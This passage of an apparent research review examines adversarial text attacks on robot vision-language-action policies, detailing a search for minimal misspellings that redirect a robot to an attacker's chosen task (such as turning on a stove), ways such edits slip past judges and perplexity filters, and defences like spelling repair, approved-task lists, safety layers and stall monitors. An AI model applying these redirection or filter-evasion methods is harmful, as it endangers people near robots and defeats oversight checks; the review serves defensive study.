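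The last check is whether the prompt still describes the original task. A program corrects the spelling, extracts the verb, object, relation and destination, and compares all four with the original. Another program confirms that, among the robot's known commands, the original is clearly the closest match to the prompt. A small language model must then also classify the task as unchanged.

These rules exclude the code-like strings and override sentences that made OpenVLA fail in 2025, but they don't show that a person would miss the change. People labelled some prompts to help tune the language-model judge, but no human approved the prompts during the search. Anyone who looks can see a misspelt "stove", although most readers would probably take it for a typing error and ignore it.

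### Using the policy as its own reference

The search relies on the fact that the robot already does what the attacker wants when someone asks for it plainly. At any camera image, a program can run the policy with the original instruction, with the attacker's true instruction and with the candidate, and compare the three movements. It divides the squared distances by the distance between the two reference movements:

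d_target = ‖candidate − attacker's‖² / ‖original − attacker's‖²

d_original = ‖candidate − original‖² / ‖original − attacker's‖²

A good candidate has a small d_target and a larger d_original. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the original instruction moves the gripper 2 cm to the right, the attacker's instruction moves it 2 cm to the left, and the candidate moves it 1 cm to the left. The candidate's squared distance is 1 from the attacker's movement and 9 from the original one. Dividing each by 16, the squared distance between those two movements, gives a d_target of 0.06 and a d_original of 0.56, so the candidate looks promising for this image.

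The program compares decoded movements rather than tokens, so it works on policies that have no action tokens. It also gives partial credit for movements close to the target, which the token loss in GCG does not. The attacker can use gradients to find candidate edits when they are available, but the search can run without them, using only misspellings, moved spaces and similar changes.

The search starts with images from two runs, one under each reference instruction. It scores candidate prompts on those images and runs the best ones in the simulator. It then adds the images from those runs to its set, labels them with the two reference movements and scores a new batch of prompts. The scoring gives more weight to early images and to images where the two instructions call for clearly different movements. Once a prompt works, the search undoes the prompt's edits one at a time and keeps the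 shortest version that still succeeds. The procedure adapts DAgger, an imitation learning method in which an expert labels the situations the learner itself gets into.

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested reduced versions of the search on π0.5, a model with continuous outputs, in LIBERO's Goal suite:

| Search | Redirection rate (%) |
|---|---|
| Random allowed edits | 11.7 |
| Candidates scored on stored images | 54.8 |
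| Comparison with the attacker's instruction only | 71.6 |
| Both comparisons, no new images added | 79.3 |
| Full search | 95.1 |

The random edits serve as a control and show that the search accounts for most of the effect. The contribution of the new images is less clear because the 54.8% and 79.3% versions have the same listed components (both comparisons and no new images). Adding images makes a difference of either 40 points or 16, depending on which version is the right baseline.

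The reported average of about 42 policy queries per success for the full search is also hard to believe. By the paper's definition, this count includes the runs under both reference instructions and the final check. π0.5 made one query for every five movements. At 184 movements each, the average length of an episode without an attack in the *SABER* experiments, those three runs alone would take about 110 queries.

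An image attack independently supports the objection to stored images. In *Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched for one faint pattern per pair of tasks and added it to every camera image. Patterns trained on stored images redirected five models in 46.9% of runs on average, compared with 85.2% for patterns trained on images from the attacked runs. In one scene, three patterns trained on stored images matched the target movements on those images more closely than the successful pattern did, but all three failed when the robot ran.

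Fresh images produced only part of that gain, raising the rate on one of the five models from 43.6% to 58.4%. Concentrating the search on the point where the robot's progress stalled raised it further, to 89.2%. For patches that covered a small part of the image, the whole method added only seven points on average and made the attack slightly worse on one model.

### How small errors add up

Puthumanaillam and colleagues also derive a tracking bound, which limits how far the robot can drift from the run that the attacker's true instruction would have produced. Let εₖ be the difference at step k between the candidate's movement and the movement under the attacker's instruction, both computed in the situation that the candidate has brought about. A step here is one query and the movements that follow it. After K steps, the distance δ between the two runs satisfies

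δ ≤ L × (αᴷ⁻¹ε₀ + αᴷ⁻²ε₁ + … + εₖ₋₁), where the last term is the error at the final step.

The action constant L is how far a difference in movement can shift the robot and the objects. The growth factor α is how much an existing gap between the runs can widen in one step. The gap starts at zero because both runs begin in the same position. After each step, it is at most α times the previous gap plus L times the new error. Applying this bound K times gives the formula.

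If L is 1 and the error is 0.001 at each of 20 steps, a growth factor of 1 means the errors add up to a gap of at most 20 × 0.001 = 0.020. With a growth factor of 1.1, the gap can reach 0.001 × (1.1²⁰ − 1) / 0.1 = 0.057. The first step's error then counts 1.1¹⁹ ≈ 6.1 times as much as the last step's, which is why the search gives early images more weight.

The gap matters only if it changes the outcome. If the bowl counts as on the plate anywhere within 0.03 of its reference position, in the same units, the bound guarantees the attacker's outcome for a growth factor of 1 but not for 1.1. A similar margin must also ensure that the original task doesn't count as done. The attack can still succeed when the bound gives no guarantee.

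The bound soon becomes useless in long episodes. OpenVLA makes a new query after every movement, and with a growth factor of 1.1 the bound allows a gap of about 1.9 million after 200 steps from the same small error. The formula for α also treats every reaction of the reference policy as widening the gap, although a competent policy often narrows it. The proof also assumes that small differences have small effects, which is false at a grasp, where a gripper a few millimetres off may miss the bowl. Puthumanaillam and colleagues acknowledge the problem with contact and don't estimate the constants for any robot. The bound therefore gives a reason to use the images a prompt produces in the search, but it can't predict a success rate.

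### Staying on the wrong task as the view changes

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested whether an altered prompt kept its effect throughout a run. They saved the images from an attacked run and, for each image, compared the movement produced by the altered prompt with those produced by the original instruction and the attacker's instruction. The altered prompt's movements were closer to those of the attacker's instruction for most of the run, especially where the two instructions called for different movements. They plot this result for one run and do not give a rate over many episodes.

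When an attack redirects the task, the image and the arm's movement keep changing, unlike when the arm is frozen. The attack probably still works because the prompt only has to select the task. The policy has learned from demonstrations how to carry a bowl to a plate and correct a slightly crooked reach, so it needs no further help from the attacker.

If so, the earlier estimate of how quickly a suffix stops producing a fixed target action doesn't apply to redirection. One poor movement matters little as long as the prompt still makes the policy aim for the plate at the next step. The policy doesn't recover this way when a suffix targets one raw motor command, because no demonstration taught the policy to return to that command after a miss.

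### Results on nine models

The main experiment covered all four LIBERO suites. The rates count only eligible episodes, in which the robot manages both tasks when asked plainly.

| Model | How it outputs movements | Redirection rate (%) | Characters changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | continuous values | 97.5 | 2.6 |
| GR00T-N1 | continuous values | 96.8 | 2.5 |
| π0-FAST | compressed action tokens | 95.6 | 2.4 |
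| SmolVLA | continuous values | 94.7 | 3.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | continuous values | 93.9 | 3.8 |
| MolmoAct | action tokens | 93.4 | 3.1 |
| OpenVLA | action tokens | 91.8 | 3.7 |
| Octo | continuous values | 88.6 | 4.2 |
| VLA-0 | numbers written as text | 82.8 | 5.4 |

The last column contains means, although the paper labels them medians. The median of whole numbers can't be 3.7, and the figures match the averages of the four suites.

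OpenVLA failed its original task in 94.6% of eligible episodes, and nearly all of these failures ended in the outcome the attacker chose (91.8% of eligible episodes).

Every model was hardest to redirect in the Long suite, where OpenVLA's rate fell to 86.0% and VLA-0's to 76.7%. Those tasks have more stages, so the robot has more chances to make a mistake on the attacker's task too. More reliable models may be easier to redirect because they make fewer such mistakes. π0.5 and GR00T-N1 are among the most reliable models without an attack, while OpenVLA and Octo are the least reliable and rank near the bottom of the table. VLA-0 is the clear exception, since it completes 94.7% of its normal tasks but is relatively hard to redirect.

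### One episode at a time, and only known tasks

The redirection rates are lower as a share of all episodes. If 46% to 69% of OpenVLA's episodes were eligible, as estimated earlier, its redirection rate of 91.8% corresponds to 42% to 64% of all episodes. The same calculation gives 84% to 89% for π0.5, which fails less often.

The final test also reuses the same episode as the search, with the objects in the same positions. It fixes the random seed too for the four models that generate movements from random noise. The search may try over a hundred prompts in the simulator, so one could succeed by luck. If each prompt had a 2% chance of working, 128 independent attempts would produce at least one success 92% of the time. Luck can't be the main explanation for π0.5 on the Goal suite, though, because random edits succeeded in 11.7% of episodes despite using far more queries per success.

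A prompt that works in one arrangement of objects might fail after someone moves the bowl a few centimetres. Ye and colleagues tested their image patterns on layouts that the search had not used, and the patterns still redirected 75.9% of runs. Puthumanaillam and colleagues ran no equivalent test in simulation, so nobody knows how often one misspelling would work across many kitchens.

The eligibility rule raises a larger problem, because other researchers have found that some of these policies often ignore a plain request for a different task. Xie and Alanwar kept the scene fixed and swapped in the instruction for another task that was possible there. Both policies they tested nearly always followed the new instruction in the Goal suite, but usually didn't in the Object suite, where the layout reveals the task.

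| Completes the other task when told to (%) | Goal suite | Object suite |
|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT, Xie and Alanwar | 97 | 0–1 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, Puthumanaillam and colleagues | 95.1 | 97.2 |
| π0.5, Xie and Alanwar | 97 | 28 |
| π0.5, Puthumanaillam and colleagues | 92.5 | 96.8 |

The Object results are very hard to reconcile. Different model versions or choices of target might explain some of the gap, but Xie and Alanwar also trained a single OpenVLA-OFT policy on all four suites, and it still did not follow the swapped instruction on Object. When Fei and colleagues asked for tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, the robots usually kept reaching for the original object too. A policy that doesn't fetch the tomato sauce when told to is unlikely to do so because "alphabet soup" is misspelled.

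The Spatial suite is also puzzling. Its ten tasks have the same goal and differ only in where the objects start, so the attacker's task has to come from outside the suite. Yet OpenVLA-OFT reportedly completed that task in 95.9% of episodes when asked to. Puthumanaillam and colleagues don't state how many episodes each rate covers, but they have released their code, so others can check. Until someone does, the Goal results are the most credible. Redirection rates in that suite range from 83.1% for VLA-0 to 97.9% for π0.5, though the paper reports 95.1% for π0.5 in its comparison of search methods and doesn't explain the difference.

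Even where the rates hold up, the attacker can choose only among outcomes the policy has already learned to produce. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* (2026) cites a study of GR00T N1.7 that explains failures as instructions retrieving stored trajectories. On that view, a misspelling retrieves the wrong trajectory rather than creating a new one, so it would not make a robot throw objects if it had never learned to throw. But a learned task can still be dangerous in the wrong place, such as turning on a stove, which LIBERO's robots can do.

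### Tests on a robot arm

The hardware tests used an SO-100, a small tabletop arm with five joints and a gripper. Puthumanaillam and colleagues trained π0.5, SmolVLA and GR00T-N1 on 20 tasks, with 50 demonstrations of each task for each model, and searched for the prompts on the arm. They then ran 15 trials per condition. Before every trial, a person put the objects back with random changes of up to about 3 cm and 15 degrees, so a prompt had to work despite some variation that the simulated tests did not include.

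The robots reliably completed their original tasks with the normal instruction, but their success rates fell sharply with the altered one. The paper plots these rates without giving exact figures. The drop doesn't by itself show that the robots were redirected to a different task, because an arm that misses the bowl also fails.

For comparison, Ye and colleagues put a printed patch on the wall to try to make a similar arm pick up a watch instead of a toy bee. The arm picked up the watch in 8 of 15 trials, compared with 4 of 15 when the patch was trained on stored images. Their patches also had redirection rates well below 100% in simulation, so the drop on real hardware may be modest, but 15 trials are too few to measure it precisely.

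### Continuous outputs give no protection

Models without action tokens were no harder to redirect than models with them, which suggests that the vocabulary OpenVLA shares between text and movements is not what makes robots easy to control through text. The search redirected the five models with continuous outputs 94.3% of the time on average, compared with 93.6% for the three models with action tokens. In the most similar pair, it redirected OpenVLA-OFT, the successor to OpenVLA with continuous outputs, slightly more often than OpenVLA itself (93.9% against 91.8%).

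In the freezing experiments, RoboGCG's token-level search never held the arm still on π0-FAST, probably because its target was hard to match exactly. The newer search accepts any movement close to the right one. Its redirection rate of 95.6% with two or three changed characters makes it very unlikely that RoboGCG failed because text has little influence on the model.

Models with continuous outputs don't seem to resist an attacker who searches for effective disturbances any better than models that output tokens one at a time. *DRIFT* cites earlier evidence of an advantage, from a benchmark in which flow-matching models, particularly π0, withstood simple disturbances much better than the token-based models. But in the image experiments by Ye and colleagues, the model with FAST action tokens was the hardest of five to redirect with a pattern over the whole image, at 56.8% against 89% to 96%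 for the others. With small patches, it was the third hardest.

VLA-0 does not fit the shared-vocabulary argument well. It was the hardest model to redirect, even though its text and actions share tokens more completely than those of any other model tested. VLA-0 also averages several predictions before it moves, which would weaken a prompt that works only some of the time, so its resistance does not show that a shared vocabulary protects a model.

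VLA-0 may also be better at reading text, because Goyal and colleagues left the original model's vocabulary intact. It might therefore recognise a misspelt "stove". Running the same search without the averaging would help separate these explanations.

In all nine models, the instruction helps choose the task at every query, and redirection seems to depend more on this than on the vocabulary.

### Tracing the effect to the destination word

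Puthumanaillam and colleagues used activation patching to find where a misspelling acts inside π0.5. A transformer keeps a running vector for each token, called the residual stream, and every layer adds to it. The researchers ran the model on one image with the altered prompt, replacing the vector of one token at one layer with the corresponding vector from the run with the original prompt. If the movement then turned back towards the original task, that vector carried the attack's effect.

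The misspelt destination word split into several fragments. Restoring the vectors of those fragments removed the resemblance to the attacker's movement, while restoring the vectors for "put" or "bowl" had little effect. This method, called patching, tests whether the activations affect the movement, so it gives stronger evidence than finding information in the network. *Meaning Reaches Object Choice but Not Completion* reports that the name of another object could be read from the activations of GR00T N1.7 even though that name didn't control which object the robot approached.

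The trace covers only the first group of movements after a single image in one example, averaged over ten random seeds. The comparison words, "put" and "bowl", are a weak control because they are spelt the same in both prompts. Their vectors can differ only through the influence of the misspelt word, so restoring them was unlikely to change much. Editing the verb or the object instead might give a different map.

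In *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?*, Wulff and Cangelosi (2026) examined the part of π0.5 that generates movements, using 10,000 moments from LIBERO demonstrations. They replaced words with synonyms, broader terms, opposite directions or the names of objects that weren't in the scene. Reversing a direction, such as "left" to "right", had the largest estimated effect. Changing verbs mattered slightly more than changing nouns, which seems to fit poorly with an attack that works through a noun.

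But those estimates come from attribution patching, which uses gradients to approximate the results of activation patching. Wulff and Cangelosi found a correlation of only 0.09 between the two methods on π0.5. The estimates are also averages over ordinary word changes, whereas the attack uses a rare misspelling found by a search. Most changes to a noun can have little effect on a policy even if a few have a large effect.

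The trace shows where the misspelling acts but not why it leads to the plate. π0.5 may have learned only a handful of destinations for each scene, so that a garbled word has to resemble "plate" only slightly more than the alternatives. Xie and Alanwar found that when instructions in the Goal suite are unreadable, π0.5 falls back on one default task, which happened to be the requested one 7% to 12% of the time. Random edits redirected the same model in 11.7% of episodes, about the rate expected if they only made the instruction unreadable and the default task sometimes matched the attacker's target. The full search gained another 83 percentage points, which requires a misspelling that selects a particular task.

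## Checking the instruction and the action before the robot moves

To stop a text attack, a defender can check the instruction before the model reads it or the movement before the arm carries it out. A monitor may also catch the attack later by noticing that the arm is not making progress. Most research deals with the movement. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) lists 61 records of defences up to mid-August 2026. 46 of them cover the point where actions leave the model and 8 cover the user's instruction, though one record can count under several headings.

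The instruction is convenient to check because it stays the same for the whole episode. The check runs once, and the robot can wait a second for the result, whereas a check on movements has to keep up with the control loop.

### Repairing the text

Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested five ways of cleaning up an instruction before it reaches π0.5, using their redirection attack in LIBERO's Goal suite.

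| Repair | Redirection rate (%) | Normal success kept (%) | Attack prompts the repair altered (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.1 | 100.0 | 0.0 |
| Unicode clean-up | 92.4 | 99.7 | 18.9 |
| Whitespace clean-up | 83.7 | 99.4 | 41.8 |
| Punctuation removed | 58.3 | 98.6 | 73.6 |
| Spelling correction | 31.8 | 96.9 | 82.7 |
| Nearest approved task | 7.4 | 94.2 | 100.0 |

Unicode clean-up replaces unusual versions of a character, such as full-width letters, with the ordinary one. Spelling correction replaces an unknown word with the closest word on a list of task words, provided that only one word is closest and it differs by no more than one or two letters. This can fail when a symbol in the middle of a word splits it into pieces that don't resemble anything on the list. Removing punctuation first would prevent some of these failures, but Puthumanaillam and colleagues tested each repair separately.

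The last repair replaces the user's text with the highest-scoring command on an approved list, so the model never receives the original text. Each command's score is the average of its word overlap and letter similarity with the user's text. Suppose the list contains "put the bowl on the stove" and "put the bowl on the plate", and the user's text is the first command with an extra letter in "stove". Five of the six words match both commands, so the word scores tie at 0.83. The text is one edit away from the stove command and about four from the plate command. The averages are therefore roughly 0.90 and 0.84, and the model receives the correctly spelled stove command.

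With this repair, an attacker can no longer pick a movement and can only try to trigger the wrong approved command. This still worked 7.4% of the time, which is a little surprising because the attack's rules require the original command to be the closest match. Presumably the two programs measure closeness differently.

The drawback is that the robot accepts only listed tasks. If the list has no command for putting one thing next to another, "move the mug next to the plate" may become "put the mug on the plate". The version in the experiment always picks the best match, however poor, so it doesn't refuse a request that matches nothing on the list. Requiring a minimum match score would fix that, but the robot would refuse more requests.

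The 94.2% doesn't measure how much a fixed list restricts users, because LIBERO doesn't test requests for unlisted tasks. It is unclear why normal success fell at all, since a benchmark instruction on the list should map to itself and leave the robot's behaviour unchanged. The list may have worded some tasks differently. A fixed list takes almost nothing away from a factory arm with twenty jobs, but it removes most of the usefulness of a household robot that people buy because it understands free speech.

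### Whether the attacker adapted

A defence can look strong merely because the attacker didn't know about it. Puthumanaillam and colleagues say their attacker did know about each repair, because they reran the search for each one and passed every candidate suffix through the repair before it reached π0.5.

The last column of the table doesn't seem to fit an attack adapted to each repair. Under whitespace clean-up, 41.8% of the attack prompts still contained irregular spacing, which the clean-up then removed. Since this spacing has no effect on the defended robot, and the search is meant to undo edits it doesn't need, an adapted attacker should have returned almost no such prompts. The figures look more like the result of passing old attack prompts through each repair.

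If that is what happened, the rates for the weaker repairs are probably too low, because an attacker could switch to misspellings made only of letters, which whitespace clean-up and punctuation removal don't change. The result for the approved list depends less on whether this happened, since that repair leaves the attacker so few options.

The tests also cover only one model and one suite, though *Encoded but Not in Control* (2026) reports that replacing a noun affects π0.5 more in Goal than in the other suites.

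Because the attack allows only readable prompts, these tests don't show how well the repairs would work against a gibberish suffix. The approved list should stop all of the suffix's tokens from reaching the model. Spelling correction would probably leave most of the suffix unchanged, since the fragments are too different from any listed word. Nobody seems to have tested either repair on a gibberish suffix.

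### Flagging improbable text

Gibberish has a weakness that misspellings mostly lack, which is that a language model finds it very improbable. The usual measure is perplexity. For a text of n tokens it is

perplexity = exp( −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)] )

A perplexity of 300 means that the tokens were, on average, as hard to predict as a random pick from 300 equally likely options. A perplexity filter rejects any text whose perplexity is above a chosen threshold.

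Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) tested a perplexity filter on five chat models in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity of any plain AdvBench request, and the filter caught nearly every GCG suffix. A second version, which checked short windows of text separately so that a long normal passage could not hide a strange one, did just as well. In *Can an Individual Manipulate the Collective Decisions of Multi-Agents?* (2025), ordinary AdvBench requests had perplexities between about 6 and 320, while most GCG prompts exceeded 6,000.

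Jain and colleagues found that the plain filter also wrongly flagged about 6% of ordinary instructions, and the windowed filter about 9%. They considered this too many for a chatbot that drops flagged prompts, and suggested sending those prompts to other checks instead.

Attackers can also optimise for fluency. When Jain and colleagues added this aim to GCG, the strings could nearly always pass the plain filter. Only about a fifth passed the windowed filter, and by then the attack worked about as well as making the request with no suffix. Shorter strings did somewhat better. Three years later, *GhostPrompt* (2026) tested attacks on models that take images and text. The filter again flagged almost every suffix at first, but an adapted version of the attack lowered the perplexity and recovered much of its success. Methods that write fluent text from the start avoid the problem altogether. Prompts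 from AutoDAN, one such method, had perplexities between 12 and 270, well inside the normal range.

A one-letter change to a robot instruction would probably pass a perplexity check as well. In an example with invented probabilities, an instruction of six tokens, each with a probability of 1/20, has a perplexity of 20. A misspelling that splits the last word into three fragments, with probabilities of 1/1,000, 1/50 and 1/5, raises the perplexity to about 31. Adding 20 gibberish tokens, each with a probability of 1/10,000, to the correct instruction would raise it to about 2,400. A threshold of 320 would stop the suffix but miss the misspelling. It would also miss the override sentence that made OpenVLA fail in 2025, because that sentence is ordinary English.

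Robot instructions are more uniform than chat requests, so a developer might be able to use a much lower threshold. That could catch some deliberate misspellings along with every accidental typo, which may be acceptable if the robot only asks the user to confirm. But this is speculation. No test of a perplexity filter on robot instructions appears to have been published in 2025 or 2026, and none of the input filters in the survey by Liu, Guo and colleagues works this way.

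### Random edits, a judge and a protective prompt

Li and colleagues tested three text defences on OpenVLA for their AttackVLA benchmark, but against a backdoor, not suffixes. They used their backdoor for long action sequences, whose triggers are a phrase in the instruction and an object in view. Without a defence, the backdoor worked in 75.4% of trials.

SmoothLLM, a defence designed for chat models, randomly changes the text to try to disrupt whatever the attacker inserted. It left the backdoor's success rate at 75.6%. Using DeepSeek-Chat, a language model, to identify instructions containing triggers reduced the rate to 54.7%. Safe prompting, which adds a sentence before the instruction telling the robot to perform only normal tasks, reduced the rate to zero, but the robot's success rate on normal tasks without a trigger also fell to zero.

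Safe prompting stopped the robot from doing anything useful, so it did not separate good instructions from bad ones. This is consistent with how easily unfamiliar text disrupts OpenVLA. Safe prompting would look like a perfect defence to someone who saw only the attack's success rate.

The SmoothLLM result is weak evidence about suffixes, because poisoned training can teach a model to react to a trigger even when a few characters around it change. GCG picks each token for its exact effect in combination with the others, so a GCG suffix is probably more fragile. But random edits also damage the genuine instruction, and a defender would have to check that the robot can still follow it. Paraphrasing the instruction with a language model, another defence that Jain and colleagues found promising for chat models, has the same problem. OpenVLA lost about 50 points of task success when Fei and colleagues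 merely reworded its instructions.

A judge would probably have trouble detecting the misspellings that redirect a task, because the search for them already discards any candidate that no longer reads as the original task. A judge that checked for odd spelling instead of a changed meaning might do better.

### Altering the movement as little as possible

Once the model has produced a movement, a defence can ignore the text and ask whether the movement is safe. A control barrier function does this with geometry. Let h be the gap between the gripper and an obstacle, so that h is zero when they touch. The software then requires

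rate of change of h ≥ −10 × h

At a gap of 5 cm, the gripper may approach at up to 50 cm per second. At 1 cm the limit is 10 cm per second, and at zero it may not get any closer. If the model's command satisfies the rule, it goes through unchanged. Otherwise the software finds the closest command that does.

The rule and the factor of 10 come from *VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025), which added such a layer, called AEGIS, to π0.5. The researchers placed extra obstacles in 16 LIBERO tasks and ran 1,600 episodes. The share of episodes without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%, and task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the robot no longer hid its own target by knocking things over. The calculation took about a third of a millisecond per step.

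This check doesn't alter the action of a frozen arm. When neither the arm nor the obstacle moves, the rate of change of h is zero, which is never less than −10 × h as long as the gap isn't negative. The rule would change the action only if something moved towards the arm, and Hu and colleagues leave fast-moving obstacles to future work. A redirected task also passes, since putting the bowl on the plate involves no more collisions than putting it on the stove. The rule doesn't cover the gripper's opening and closing, so a suffix could still make the robot drop a glass.

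AEGIS could help against a suffix that drives the arm sideways into objects, but the attacker's text also reaches this safety layer. A vision-language model uses the scene and the instruction to identify the single most critical object, which the layer treats as the obstacle. Hu and colleagues tested only ordinary tasks, so it is unknown whether a suffix tuned to the robot policy would also mislead this second model. They blame most of the remaining collisions on errors in finding the obstacle. Others occur because the layer protects only the gripper. *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026) cites several newer filters, including one that handles multiple arm links and moving hazards.

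Li, Yin and colleagues warn in their survey that such layers can be too cautious. Repeated corrections push the robot into positions that weren't in its training data, and it then fails its task. Hu and colleagues also saw this happen. Their layer still improved task success on balance, except in the Long suite, where longer tasks give the corrections more time to add up and success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%.

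### Noticing that nothing is happening

To detect a freeze, a check must look for a lack of progress as well as stillness, because an arm also pauses while it closes its gripper. *Affordance Field Intervention* (2025) therefore describes a rule that requires the arm to be both barely moving and far from its target.

*Diagnosing and Recovering from Observation-Space Shift at Long-Horizon Skill Seams* (Wagh, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports one of the more detailed tests of a stall monitor, though on ordinary stalls rather than attacks. A small network estimates the robot's progress on its current task from camera images, and an alarm goes off when the estimate stops rising. In simulation, the monitor caught 95% of stalls with a 7% false-alarm rate. On a real arm running π0.5, it caught 50% of failures with 26% false alarms, which isn't clearly better than chance in 45 trials. The outside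 camera often couldn't show whether a grasp had failed. A completely motionless arm should be easier to detect because its joint sensors directly register the lack of movement, so the hardware figures may be too pessimistic for a freezing attack.

A common kind of anomaly detector predicts the next camera image and raises an alarm when the prediction is wrong. It is bad at detecting stalls because images of a motionless arm are easy to predict. Wagh and colleagues found that the prediction error fell during stalls instead of rising. *Stuck in Place* (2026) reports a related fault in planners that forecast the results of their own movements. In four block-pushing settings, at least 97% of failures were stalls, during which the planner kept forecasting progress although the block wasn't moving. A stall monitor therefore has to measure progress independently of the model's forecasts.

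The robot's response to an alarm matters just as much. *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack* (2026) describes a controller that retraces the arm's recent motion and then hands control back to the unchanged model. That makes sense after an unlucky grasp, but an adversarial suffix is still in the instruction when the model resumes control. An arm that froze on the first image also has no motion to retrace.

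The method in *Body and Soul* (2026) is a better fit. It counts the steps since the robot last made verified progress, such as moving at least 2 cm closer to its target. When the count reaches 120 for one of its policies, a vision-language model reviews the remaining goal and may issue a more specific instruction. A new instruction would remove the suffix unless the reviewing model copied it. Both methods are meant for ordinary failures, so this advantage is a prediction.

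Removing an attack late may not save the episode. In *Beyond Patch Removal* (2026), only 36.2% of episodes in the Long suite were still recoverable when an adversarial image patch was removed after five action chunks, compared with 89.9% after a control disturbance that pushed the robot off course by a similar amount. A freeze is easier to recover from because a motionless arm leaves the scene much as it was, unless something else, such as a lit stove, keeps running.

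### Time limits and stop controls

A time limit always detects a frozen arm, and it doesn't need a camera or a model. In Hu and colleagues' simulations, the limit was 300 steps, or 15 seconds, for most tasks and 27.5 seconds for the Long suite. A real household task would need a longer limit, so an attacker could freeze the arm for longer. If the software then restarts the robot with the same instruction, the arm will probably freeze again. A time limit also doesn't help against redirection, because the robot finishes the wrong task within the limit.

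No text can switch off an emergency stop that operates below the model. It can help against a suffix that makes the arm swing or drop things, if somebody reacts quickly enough, but it does nothing against a freeze because the arm has already stopped. There seems to be no published test of an emergency stop against a text attack on a VLA.

Automatic stops can help an attacker. Liu, Guo and colleagues describe an attack that triggers a robot's own safety behaviour, so that it repeatedly refuses or halts, and they warn that cautious monitors may cause frequent false stops. A stall detector whose only response is to shut the robot down would help anyone trying to disable it, so the detector should alert a person or discard the instruction instead. If the danger comes from another machine, the stop control has to act on that machine. For example, a timer can turn off a stove whether or not the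 robot's arm can move.
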